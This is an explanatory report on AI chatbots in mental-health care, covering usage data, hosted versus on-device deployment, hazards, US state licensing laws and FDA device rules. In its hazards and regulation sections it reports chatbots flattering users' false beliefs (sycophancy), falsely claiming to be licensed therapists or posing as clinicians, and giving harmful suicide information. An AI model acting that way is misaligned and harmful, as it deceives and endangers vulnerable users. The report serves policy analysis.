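# AI in mental-health care: clinical safety, privacy and governance requirements, and the choice between hosted and local deployment

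## AI tools in mental-health care and the ways they can fail

AI tools in mental-health care are programs that talk with people about their distress, help clinicians assess and record it, or monitor for signs of it. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent replies to almost anything a person types. Health services buy and supervise some of these tools, but many people instead use a chatbot on their own phone, usually one that its makers never intended for mental-health care.

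People in the field disagree about who may offer AI help to someone with a mental-health problem, and what proof of safety and benefit they must provide first. They also disagree about whether the models should run on a company's servers, as nearly all do now, or on the patient's phone or the clinic's own machines.

### Four kinds of tool

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI assistants built for any subject, and people also use them for emotional support. Purpose-built therapy chatbots are designed to deliver psychological support or treatment. Older ones follow a script. Woebot, launched in 2017, relied mainly on replies that its staff had written in advance. Its founder, Alison Darcy, recounts in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that it repeatedly reminded users that it was a robot, that it was not a crisis service and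 that no human was reading along. Newer therapy chatbots generate each reply during the conversation, so nobody checks it before the user sees it.

An app with "therapy" in its name may share its underlying model with a general-purpose chatbot. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* counted about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026, and executives said that smaller apps run on models from OpenAI or other developers. Makers often deny in the small print that their apps treat anything. This matters legally because a product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker claims for it, largely decides whether it counts as a medical device or as a wellness product, which is not claimed to diagnose or treat a disorder. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI by November 2025, none of them for mental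 health, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026), a guide for health-service managers in England, lists clinician-facing tools such as scribes that listen to an appointment and draft the note, and triage aids that sort referrals. One triage aid, Limbic Access, chooses which of six anxiety questionnaires to give people who refer themselves for therapy. Some triage tools are much cruder. For example, a fixed rule might send everyone who scores above 15 on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, to a specialist service, without distinguishing a long-managed condition from a sudden episode.

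Passive monitoring gathers signals without requiring the person to describe how they feel. The FDA mentions wearables that track sleep and activity, and software that analyses speech, text or facial expressions.

A single safety standard for all these tools would make little sense. Daniel Barron, another contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, argues that a tool can be called safe only in relation to a defined task. For example, a tool that confuses two time zones when booking an appointment carries a different risk from one that gets a medication list wrong.

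### How many people use chatbots, and why

Survey estimates of how many people use AI chatbots for mental-health or emotional support range from about 3% to 37%, probably in large part because the surveys asked different groups of people and worded their questions differently. The 37% comes from Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, a poll of 2,000 UK adults in autumn 2025, and includes anyone who had used a chatbot, even occasionally, to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two-thirds of those users had used a general-purpose chatbot and 29% a specialised one. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports lower figures from a February 2026 survey that asked Americans about "emotional support or advice": 20% of adults under 30, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, and 2% of those 65 and over.

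Estimates for young people vary widely too. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental-health support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 at 19.2% (about 8.2 million people) in November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier. RAND's sample was older, and its question covered help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", which includes everyday distress. A similar share of these young people, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. Of the chatbot users, 63% had told nobody about it.

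People in greater distress are more likely to use AI for support, which is the more important finding for safety. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of generative-AI users in severe psychological distress turn to it for help, compared with nearly a third of adult users overall. *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a University of Bath study in which students with the lowest wellbeing were also more likely to rely on the tools. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so even small percentages represent many people. Using OpenAI's estimates from that month, Platformer calculated that 1.2 million users (0.15%) expressed suicidal intent in a given week and 560,000 (0.07%) showed signs of psychosis or mania.

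A shortage of care explains part of the demand for AI tools. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna et al., 2026) cites World Health Organization figures showing that close to a billion people have a mental disorder and that over two-thirds of those in low- and middle-income countries go untreated. The FDA counts 57.8 million American adults with a mental illness, many of whom do not get consistent treatment. In the Mental Health UK poll, 24% of users gave long waiting times as a reason for using AI. KFF Health News cites a poll in which uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI tools.

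Scarcity of care only partly explains why people use chatbots for their mental health. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) found that 60% of people who did so had used them instead of seeking formal support. Of that group, 18% could not get formal support, while 31% said they preferred the AI. RAND found that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot. More therapists would presumably reduce the demand for chatbots but not end it.

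Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group. Yet *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 49% of adults under 30 say chatbots do more to hurt lonely people who use them, while 23% say they do more to help.

### The path of a message

Suppose a woman using a small therapy app types that she has stopped sleeping and that her family would be better off without her. Under hosted deployment, where the model runs on servers of the vendor or a cloud provider, her phone encrypts the message and sends it to the app maker's server. That server typically looks up her account, saves the message to her history, and forwards it to the model provider together with earlier parts of the conversation and the app maker's standing instructions. (With ChatGPT, one company plays both roles.)

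The provider's machines have to decrypt a user's message before the model can process it. Encryption therefore protects the message from eavesdroppers in transit, but the companies that handle it can still read it. In *Who can see the conversations I have with Ebb*, Headspace describes chats with its AI companion as fully encrypted and says it limits employee access to a need-to-know basis, so some employees may have access.

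The provider may check the exchange with a safety classifier, a separate program that scores text for signs of misuse or danger, and may log the result. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, or longer when needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. These logs may contain the prompt, the reply and the classifier's output. OpenAI does not train on what business customers send this way unless they opt in. Depending on a consumer's settings, however, it may use ChatGPT conversations that draw on that person's connected health accounts to improve its models.

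A person may then read the message. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, may store prompts and have staff review them for abuse, though customers with highly sensitive data can apply for an exemption. Human review can also help the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult user nominates a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, a small trained team reviews the situation, aiming to do so within an hour, and may alert the nominated person without sharing any of the conversation.

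Providers can shorten this chain while still hosting the model. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises approved business customers who use zero data retention that it will keep neither prompts nor replies after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the option for particular models and customers, with notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. The promise also doesn't cover the app maker's own server, which still holds the woman's history.

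In local deployment, the model runs on the care provider's own servers (on-premises) or on the user's device (on-device), so data does not pass through outside companies.

| Step | Hosted | Clinic's server | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| App server | App maker's | Clinic's | None |
| Model | Provider's machines | Clinic's machines | The phone itself |
| Safety classifier | Provider's, sometimes the app maker's too | Only if the clinic installs one | Only if the app contains one |
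| Stored log | App maker and provider | Clinic | The phone, if anywhere |
| Possible human reader | Staff at either company | Clinic staff | Anyone who gets into the phone |

Bandara and colleagues built what they call a zero-egress app, in which no patient data leaves the device at any stage, including for logging or updating the model. It uses three small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Engineers fit a model on a phone by quantizing it, or storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters needs roughly 1.5 to 2 gigabytes of memory, and recent phones typically have 6 to 12. *MedPsy* (2026) reports a measured peak of 3.98 gigabytes for a medical model with 4 billion parameters running entirely on a OnePlus 13 phone.

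Keeping prompts on site does not remove what a model memorised in training, as *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) points out, and users can sometimes extract training records by querying the model. A clinic that trains a model on its own patients' notes therefore creates another way for those notes to leak. Keeping conversations on site also limits crisis alerts. Trusted Contact works because OpenAI's systems and staff have access to the conversation. A zero-egress app can show the woman in the example a helpline number, but it cannot alert anyone unless it sends data out.

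### The hazards

The most serious hazard is a missed crisis. A tool may fail to flag signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or another emergency in the user's words (a false negative), or it may flag them but fail to escalate by passing the user to a human clinician or crisis service. During testing for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, Alongside, a school-based app that the testers otherwise rated well, labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor relying on the dashboard could have missed it.

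Language models can give advice that would make a person worse, and they produce false statements in the same assured prose as true ones. In the Mental Health UK poll, 11% of users said a chatbot had given them harmful information about suicide. Models can also agree with a user's false beliefs, a subtler failure that researchers call sycophancy, and this can deepen the illness of someone with a delusion. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that the models are good at affirming what people feel, as a friend might, whereas therapy mostly makes people face what they have been avoiding.

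Dependence means relying on the tool so heavily that it crowds out other people or keeps a symptom going. For example, seeking reassurance maintains obsessive-compulsive disorder, and treatment works by withholding that reassurance, but a chatbot can supply it at any hour. Common Sense Media notes that Alongside disables its chat after 60 messages in three hours.

Bias means a tool works worse for some groups, for instance because its training data included few people from those groups or because they express symptoms differently for cultural reasons. Drift is a change in a system's behaviour after approval, caused by updates or by a change in its users. For example, if a therapy app runs on another company's model and that company replaces the model, the app's replies can change even though the app maker has changed nothing.

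The last type of failure is disclosure of confidences, in which what a user said reaches someone they never meant to tell, through a break-in, a sale of data, a court order or a curious employee.

### Why these data are sensitive

People tell chatbots things they tell no one else. One user in Arizona described them to KFF Health News as "someone that I could share more secrets with than my therapist." Such a conversation may record an addiction, an affair or a wish to die, and it often names relatives who never agreed to be mentioned. If the wrong people obtain it, it can lead to the loss of a job or promotion, become evidence in a custody dispute, or count against an application for life or disability insurance. Advertisers also want this data. Researchers and policy advocates warned KFF Health News that firms could use psychiatric data to market dubious treatments to people or charge them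 different prices. One app founder said an investor had advised against ruling out advertising, because the data was the most valuable thing about such an app.

Fear of exposure also harms people whose data never leak, because it keeps them from seeking help. Bandara and colleagues review evidence that soldiers avoid care more because of stigma and worry about their careers, security clearances and standing in the unit than because of cost or distance. Prisoners may fear that what they disclose will come up at a parole hearing. People in these positions may not use a tool if it sends their words elsewhere.

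### Who may be responsible

When a tool fails, responsibility may fall on the model developer, the product maker, the care provider or the clinician who acts on the tool's output. The developer trains the underlying model and decides when to change it. The product maker builds the app, writes its instructions and chooses what to claim for it. The care provider, such as a hospital or school, selects the tool and offers it to patients. Nicholas Jacobson, who ran a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume that developers and researchers bear the primary responsibility at the outset. NHS Providers also expects much of the buyer, including a data-protection assessment and a plan for monitoring the tool once staff are using it. The FDA warns that a clinician may not know how to oversee a patient's use of such a device, or may not be involved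 in it.

Technical choices affect how much of the monitoring each of these parties must do. OpenAI makes business customers who turn on zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for any moderation the law requires, so a company that uses this setting to make its therapy app more private also takes on more of the monitoring. A clinic that downloads an open-weight model takes on nearly all of it.

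Consumer apps often involve no care provider or clinician. In April 2026, while Common Sense Media was testing them, the apps Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores without notice to users or referral to other care. Together they had reported more than 3 million users. A therapist who dropped patients that way could face a malpractice suit and licensing board proceedings.

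## Licensed professionals only, or open access with safeguards

Unlike a therapist, a chatbot that abandons patients has no licence to lose, and American lawmakers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Illinois allows only licensed people to provide therapy and limits AI mostly to paperwork. Utah lets companies offer mental-health chatbots to the public if they follow rules on disclosure, data and safety. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have moved the state partway towards Illinois's approach.

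### The argument for licensing

State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the California bill SB 903, accepts AI as a clinician's tool but says it "cannot be the professional itself" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*). He argues that therapy works because of empathy, lived experience, ethical judgment and trust, which he believes no AI system can replicate (Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development, *SB 903*, 2026, an analysis written for legislators).

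Researchers can test part of that claim, and some of their findings count against it. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told a November 2025 meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee that AI systems score high on measures of empathy. Padilla's office cites Therabot and TherapistGPT as examples of companies selling "AI therapists". But Therabot came out of a Dartmouth research group, which reported that users' depression and anxiety improved in a randomised trial.

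The other argument for licensing is accountability. According to the Senate committee's analysis, licensed therapists in California must complete the required education and supervised experience and pass an exam. Patients can check a therapist's licence in a public register and complain to a board. Therapists must also keep confidences and report certain risks of harm. Chatbots have no such legal duties. Even if a chatbot treated depression as well as a person does, a patient it harmed would have no board to complain to.

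Scott Parker of the California Psychological Association said that a chatbot cannot provide the judgment, accountability and human connection that psychotherapy requires. Joy Alafia of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists said that the technology can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes or offer validation in place of therapy. Both associations and a union of healthcare workers co-sponsored SB 903. The associations' members stand to lose work to cheap chatbots, which is a reason to check their clinical claims against trials but doesn't refute them.

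The American Psychological Association takes a less absolute position. In a November 2025 health advisory, it warned people against relying on chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. That same month its representative, Vaile Wright, asked policymakers at the FDA meeting to demand stronger evidence before and after a product goes on sale, and to publish a list of cleared mental-health tools. Such a list would be useful only if some tools could be cleared, so the association seems to want a higher standard of proof rather than a permanent monopoly for its members.

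### The Illinois law, clause by clause

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054) took effect in August 2025. Its central clause forbids any person or company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed individual conducts it. Therapy means services provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Read literally, the word "improve" makes the definition broad enough that it could cover a chatbot that coaches anxious people through breathing exercises.

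Another clause limits what licensed professionals may do with AI in their own practice. They may not let it:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so a therapist cannot give clients a chatbot to comfort them between appointments, even if the therapist supervises it closely. The definition of a licensed professional covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors, psychiatric nurses and music therapists, but not physicians, so these limits do not appear to apply to psychiatrists.

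The ban on detecting mental states may do some harm. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, a blog commentary on the Act, levon003 points out that the ban could cover moderation filters in online communities run by clinicians, as well as tools that analyse session transcripts. It might also stop a clinic from using software to flag suicidal intent in patients' messages, since that intent is a mental state. If courts read the clause that way, the Act would remove one of the few safety functions that AI could perform under a clinician's supervision.

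Clinicians may still use AI for "administrative support", such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes preparing therapy notes, looking for trends in anonymised data (subject to a professional's review) and organising referrals. The professional remains fully responsible for everything the system produces and for how it uses data.

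If a clinician records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support, the patient must first be told in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and must then consent in writing. The patient can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up window does not count as consent. The rule applies only to recorded or transcribed sessions, so a therapist who has AI tidy up typed notes needs no consent under this clause. It also doesn't cover email search, which levon003 worried therapists might have to disclose.

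The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help or educational material that does not purport to offer therapy. A chatbot maker would struggle to claim either of the first two exemptions, because the Act defines religious counselling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people with lived experience. The self-help exemption is much easier to use. levon003 could not tell where therapy ends and self-help begins, and expected that some therapy products could present themselves as interactive self-help.

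The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not give harmed users a right to sue. A $10,000 penalty is serious for a small practice, but it would matter to a large AI company only if the department counted each user or conversation as a separate violation. The Act does not define how to count violations.

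### Banning the service or banning the claim

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026. "Ban" is imprecise here, because a legislature can forbid the service, forbid companies from claiming to offer it, or do both.

Nevada's AB 406, passed in 2025, bars companies from offering an AI system specifically programmed to provide what would count as professional mental-health care if a person provided it. It also bars them from claiming that a system can provide such care or presenting it as a therapist. The phrase "specifically programmed" largely excludes general-purpose chatbots from the first ban.

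California legislators narrowed SB 903 from restricting who could provide psychotherapy to restricting how companies could describe companion chatbots. The version that the Senate committee analysed in April 2026 would have stopped companies from providing or advertising psychotherapy, by AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducted it. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), forbade companies to advertise or purport to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, or to call such a chatbot a therapist. Legislators also removed emotional support from the definition of psychotherapeutic communication and excluded general wellness guidance. A companion app could therefore have continued to offer emotional support as long as its maker did not call it therapy. The press release's title, which promised to ban "AI therapy bots", overstated the bill.

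A company can comply with a ban on claims by rewriting its website and leaving the program unchanged, whereas a ban on the service forces it to withdraw the product or argue that the product is not therapy. Banning claims is still worthwhile where the claim itself is harmful, as when a bot poses as a clinician. At the FDA meeting, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin reported that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) records similar concern about bots posing as licensed doctors and psychologists.

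Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, over bots that posed as clinicians. States may not need a new AI law to bring such cases. In California, for example, it was already a crime to advertise treatment for a mental condition without the proper certificate, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in jail. But legislators wrote such rules for people, so when a user's invented character claims to hold a licence, a court has to decide whether the company made that claim.

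### The argument for open access

Supporters of open access point to the shortage of therapists. The Senate committee's analysis cites an American Psychological Association figure that 60% of psychologists cannot take new patients, and Padilla's office acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. Padilla concludes that companies are exploiting people who cannot find care, while the makers of wellness apps argue that those people need some kind of help now.

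Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist, spoke to the FDA's advisers on behalf of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, an app that supports people with stress and relationship problems. He argued that people are already turning to generative AI because of unmet need, and that a well-designed model can help them at low risk. He wanted the FDA to confirm that such products can remain wellness products rather than medical devices, without prescriptive new rules. When John Torous, one of the advisers, asked how Slingshot tells users about the risks, Hull said users see repeated notices, before and during use, that Ash cannot diagnose and that they should use it alongside professional care.

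Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, replied that the wellness category doesn't work because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy will heed a warning to seek it. It is also odd to advise someone to see a professional as well, as Hull's notices do, when they downloaded Ash because no therapist was available.

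Utah has gone furthest in writing open access into law. Its HB 452, passed in 2025, covers generative-AI chatbots that converse much as a therapist would, if the maker presents them as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe they can. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. With narrow exceptions, the maker may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what they type. It must label any ads in the chat and may not use a person's messages to choose which ads to show them. One investor had advised an app founder not to rule out advertising, which this last rule would limit.

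HB 452 also gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum. A company accused of breaching Utah's professional-licensing rules has a defence if it has written a safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must cover, among other things, how licensed therapists helped develop the chatbot, how the company tests it, and how the company responds to users at risk of harm. Utah can then hold the company to that policy. The defence does not require a clinical trial, so a company could qualify for it even if its carefully run chatbot does not help users.

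New York and California regulate companion chatbots, including those not described as therapeutic. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of use and every three hours while use continues.

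California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to follow safety rules when users show signs of distress or suicidal thoughts (StateScoop, *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*). Operators must also report how they handle such cases. The general duty to disclose applies only where a "reasonable person" would otherwise think they were talking to a human, and child-safety advocates told Axios that this standard invites disputes (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

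Companies liked SB 243 better than campaigners did. Tom Pickett, chief executive of Headspace, called it a "reasonable balance" and hoped it would force weaker competitors to adopt proper protocols. OpenAI also praised it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said industry pressure had watered it down to "minimal protections", according to WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. Steyer's group had wanted a stricter bill on children's access, which Newsom vetoed that same month.

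A year later Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the law lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or the child's parents, sue the company. The firm found no such right in the other AI and privacy bills it reviewed from that session.

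| Law | Applies to | Main rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 | Anyone offering therapy | Only licensed people may conduct it; AI may assist | State department, up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | AI companies, clinicians and schools | No AI built to provide professional care, and no claim that AI can provide it | Civil penalties |
| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of mental-health chatbots | Disclosure and limits on data and advertising | State consumer-protection division |
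| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | Crisis referral and regular reminders | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclosure, crisis rules, child-safety audits | Includes suits by harmed children or their parents under SB 1119 |

### Why California's governor vetoed SB 903

SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 in final votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Outside the legislature, much of the opposition concerned clinics rather than consumer apps. The California Hospital Association and its allies objected to an earlier version that would have restricted AI tools for screening and scheduling, which they said support a clinician's judgment without replacing it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, took a position of "support if amended"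 on the July version, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

The final text gave the hospitals part of what they wanted. AI could book appointments without a professional's approval. It could also give a patient a standard questionnaire, score it by the published rules and send the score to a professional, but it could not act on the score by itself. For instance, a licensed professional would have had to review and approve the decisions of a triage program that routed everyone above a certain depression score to a specialist service. A chatbot could take part directly in psychotherapy without that approval only if the FDA had cleared or approved it for that purpose and it complied with federal health-privacy law. As of November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any such chatbot.

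Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he considered its restrictions too broad, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening determinations. He invited legislators to write a new bill that preserves professional judgment without all of its requirements.

His objection to the screening rule has some merit. Services use automated triage because they have more referrals than their staff can handle, and it saves little time if a clinician has to approve every routine decision. But a screening mistake can send a suicidal person to the back of a queue, and the bill's supporters could fairly ask who would catch it. The veto also blocked the bill's ban on marketing companion chatbots as therapists, which had little to do with hospital screening. Nonalgorithmic's account mentions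 no objection to that ban, and a narrower bill could probably revive it.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. It bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed people, and it brings healthcare chatbots under California's medical-confidentiality law. California has therefore adopted part of the licensing side's principle but rejected SB 903's detailed rules for applying it.

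### Do bans push people to general-purpose chatbots?

Opponents of bans can argue that people who lose a therapy app will turn to ChatGPT, which has fewer safeguards designed for mental-health users. Even without a ban, most people in the Mental Health UK poll who used chatbots for their mental health had used general-purpose ones, so a law aimed at therapy products would miss the larger group.

Such a law also makes it legally safest for companies to say less about what their products are for, which leaves users and regulators with less to judge the products by. A company that hires psychologists, builds a chatbot to treat anxiety and openly describes it that way faces legal trouble in Illinois and Nevada. It would have a much easier defence if it sold a general-purpose assistant, even knowing that people confide in it, or if it deleted the word "therapy" from its therapy app.

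Supporters of licensing have two replies. The first is that calling a chatbot therapy is itself harmful, because people who believe they are already in therapy may stop looking for it, whereas ChatGPT's users know they are talking to a general assistant. But people can substitute a chatbot for care without mistaking it for a therapist. Most of the AI users in Mind's survey had skipped formal support, and it seems unlikely that all of them were using something with "therapy" in its name.

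The other, stronger reply is that purpose-built apps may be no safer than the chatbots that would replace them. Many share the same underlying models, and even the well-rated Alongside missed a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. How much harm a ban does by pushing people from specialised apps to ChatGPT depends on how much better the apps handle a crisis.

The surveys of chatbot use cover whole countries or single universities, so they cannot show what happened in Illinois after August 2025. Until someone compares Illinois with neighbouring states before and after that date, the size of the effect is a guess, though its direction seems fairly clear.

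Even a large effect would be a reason to write rules that also cover the chatbots people move to, not to leave therapy apps unregulated. The companion-chatbot laws come closer to this. California defines a companion chatbot by its ability to give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That definition could plausibly cover a general-purpose assistant with a good memory, whatever its maker claims it is for. Utah's HB 452 leaves more of a gap because it depends on whether the maker presents the chatbot, or a reasonable person would see it, as a source of mental-health help.

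### Can disclosure protect someone in crisis?

Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine can protect users who believe a licensed psychologist is typing the replies, since they may follow bad advice that they would have questioned from a machine. Most people who open ChatGPT already know what it is, so they learn nothing new from the disclosure.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine may make them confide more. The Senate committee's analysis cites a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, in which people who believed a computer was interviewing them were less afraid of disclosing personal information, and more willing to do so, than people who believed a human was in control. This is useful if the chatbot responds well, but a notice meant to make users cautious could also lead them to reveal more to a company. That is a good reason to combine the notice with limits on selling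 data, as Utah does.

A notice that the chatbot is software does very little for someone thinking about suicide. The woman in the earlier example, who typed that her family would be better off without her, knew she was talking to software. Supporters of open access can answer that the New York and California laws impose crisis duties as well as disclosure. But referral to a helpline helps only if the system recognises the danger and the person calls. Zuckerman's doubt applies here too, because someone who has avoided human help for months may ignore a helpline number.

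Licensing laws also leave a gap at that moment. Keeping a therapy app off the woman's phone does not give her a therapist, and she may well type the same sentence into a general-purpose chatbot. Supporters of licensing can reply that people already answer crisis lines at any hour, and that an app that keeps her talking may delay her call to one.

At the FDA meeting, Chase Chick, chief executive of Gray Sky AI, described a compromise in which members of the public talk to his company's AI and a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation raises concerns such as abuse or a risk of harm. This keeps access open while making someone who could lose their licence responsible for the software. Illinois would probably still forbid it, because the AI communicates therapeutically with clients before the counsellor steps in. The arrangement also depends on staffing. One of the FDA's advisers asked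 how to stop companies from hiring a token clinician to watch over thousands of users. Chick answered that regulators must require enough licensed staff for the number of users and hold those licence holders accountable when they cannot keep up.

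## The case for regulating therapy chatbots as medical devices

Chick's arrangement makes a licensed counsellor responsible for the software. Medical-device law instead requires the manufacturer to show a regulator that a product works and is acceptably safe before selling it. People who want this for therapy chatbots argue that software which treats depression should need the same kind of evidence as any other treatment for depression, whoever supervises it.

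Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, argued to the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that therapy chatbots should be regulated as medical devices. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records his complaints that many AI mental-health apps were already on sale without regulation and that the agency had previously cleared digital devices on limited evidence. He wanted rigorous clinical trials for any AI therapy tool.

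Users can't easily do this checking themselves. Depression often improves on its own, so someone who feels better after a month with a chatbot can't tell whether the chatbot helped. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake with every user, whereas a poor therapist harms only their own patients. Neither point depends on the claim that only a human can do therapy, so someone could reject Padilla's argument about empathy and still accept this one.

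### What makes a chatbot a device

US law counts a product as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), a briefing for the agency's advisers, explains how the agency applies this to software. Intended use means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. A maker's claims are evidence of that intent, but so are the product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it, so in principle a disclaimer doesn't settle whether the product is a device.

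Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), a law firm's account of the November meeting, gives the example of an app that sends daily motivational tips.

Other software meets the definition of a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because the risk is low, a policy called enforcement discretion. It covers an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" when their anxiety rises, and one that sends reminders to people recovering from addiction. The agency focuses on apps intended to provide therapy for a specific psychiatric disorder, which it must review before they can be sold.

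The same breathing exercise can fall into any of these groups, depending on what the maker offers it for. It is wellness if offered for everyday stress, probably falls under enforcement discretion if offered as a coping skill to patients with an anxiety disorder, and needs review if the maker calls it therapy for that disorder. A generative chatbot could offer it for all three purposes in one evening, depending on what the user types.

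### How a device reaches the market

Makers of the highest-risk devices must independently demonstrate safety and effectiveness to get premarket approval. Makers of lower-risk devices can use the 510(k) route by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. A therapy chatbot has no obvious predicate. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, none of which used AI.

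The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that pose low to moderate risk and have no predicate. The FDA would probably attach special controls, which are requirements written for that type of device. For existing software that delivers behavioural therapy alongside usual care, these controls include software validation, hazard analysis, labelling and well-controlled clinical trials.

Later makers could cite the first therapy chatbot authorised through De Novo as their predicate, so if the FDA accepted weak evidence for that product, competitors could rely on it. Diana Zuckerman told the advisers that 510(k) review was inappropriate for these tools and that the FDA should require randomised trials under the other two routes.

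Such trials are hard to design. People in behavioural-health studies often improve when given a placebo, so researchers usually compare a device with a sham that is identical except for the therapeutic element. It isn't clear how to make a sham chatbot. Pleasant conversation may comfort people even if the chatbot uses no therapeutic technique. If the sham replies badly, participants would know which group they were in.

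Software also changes after authorisation, and a significant change normally requires a new application. A maker can avoid some of these applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates. For adaptive software, the FDA would look at how specific the plan is, how it limits automatic updates, how the maker will track performance and how users will learn of changes.

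### The advisory committee's ladder of risk

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice is not binding, to consider a hypothetical product whose manufacturer kept widening its use. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the outset that the meeting was not about broadly available generative AI platforms, according to the official transcript, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The committee's advice therefore covers products offered as treatment, not ChatGPT.

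The product was a prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, for treating major depression in adults aged 22 and over who were not in therapy. The imagined patient was often tearful and had repeatedly refused therapy, but was willing to try software at home. Members thought such a device could help people in rural and under-resourced areas get treatment sooner.

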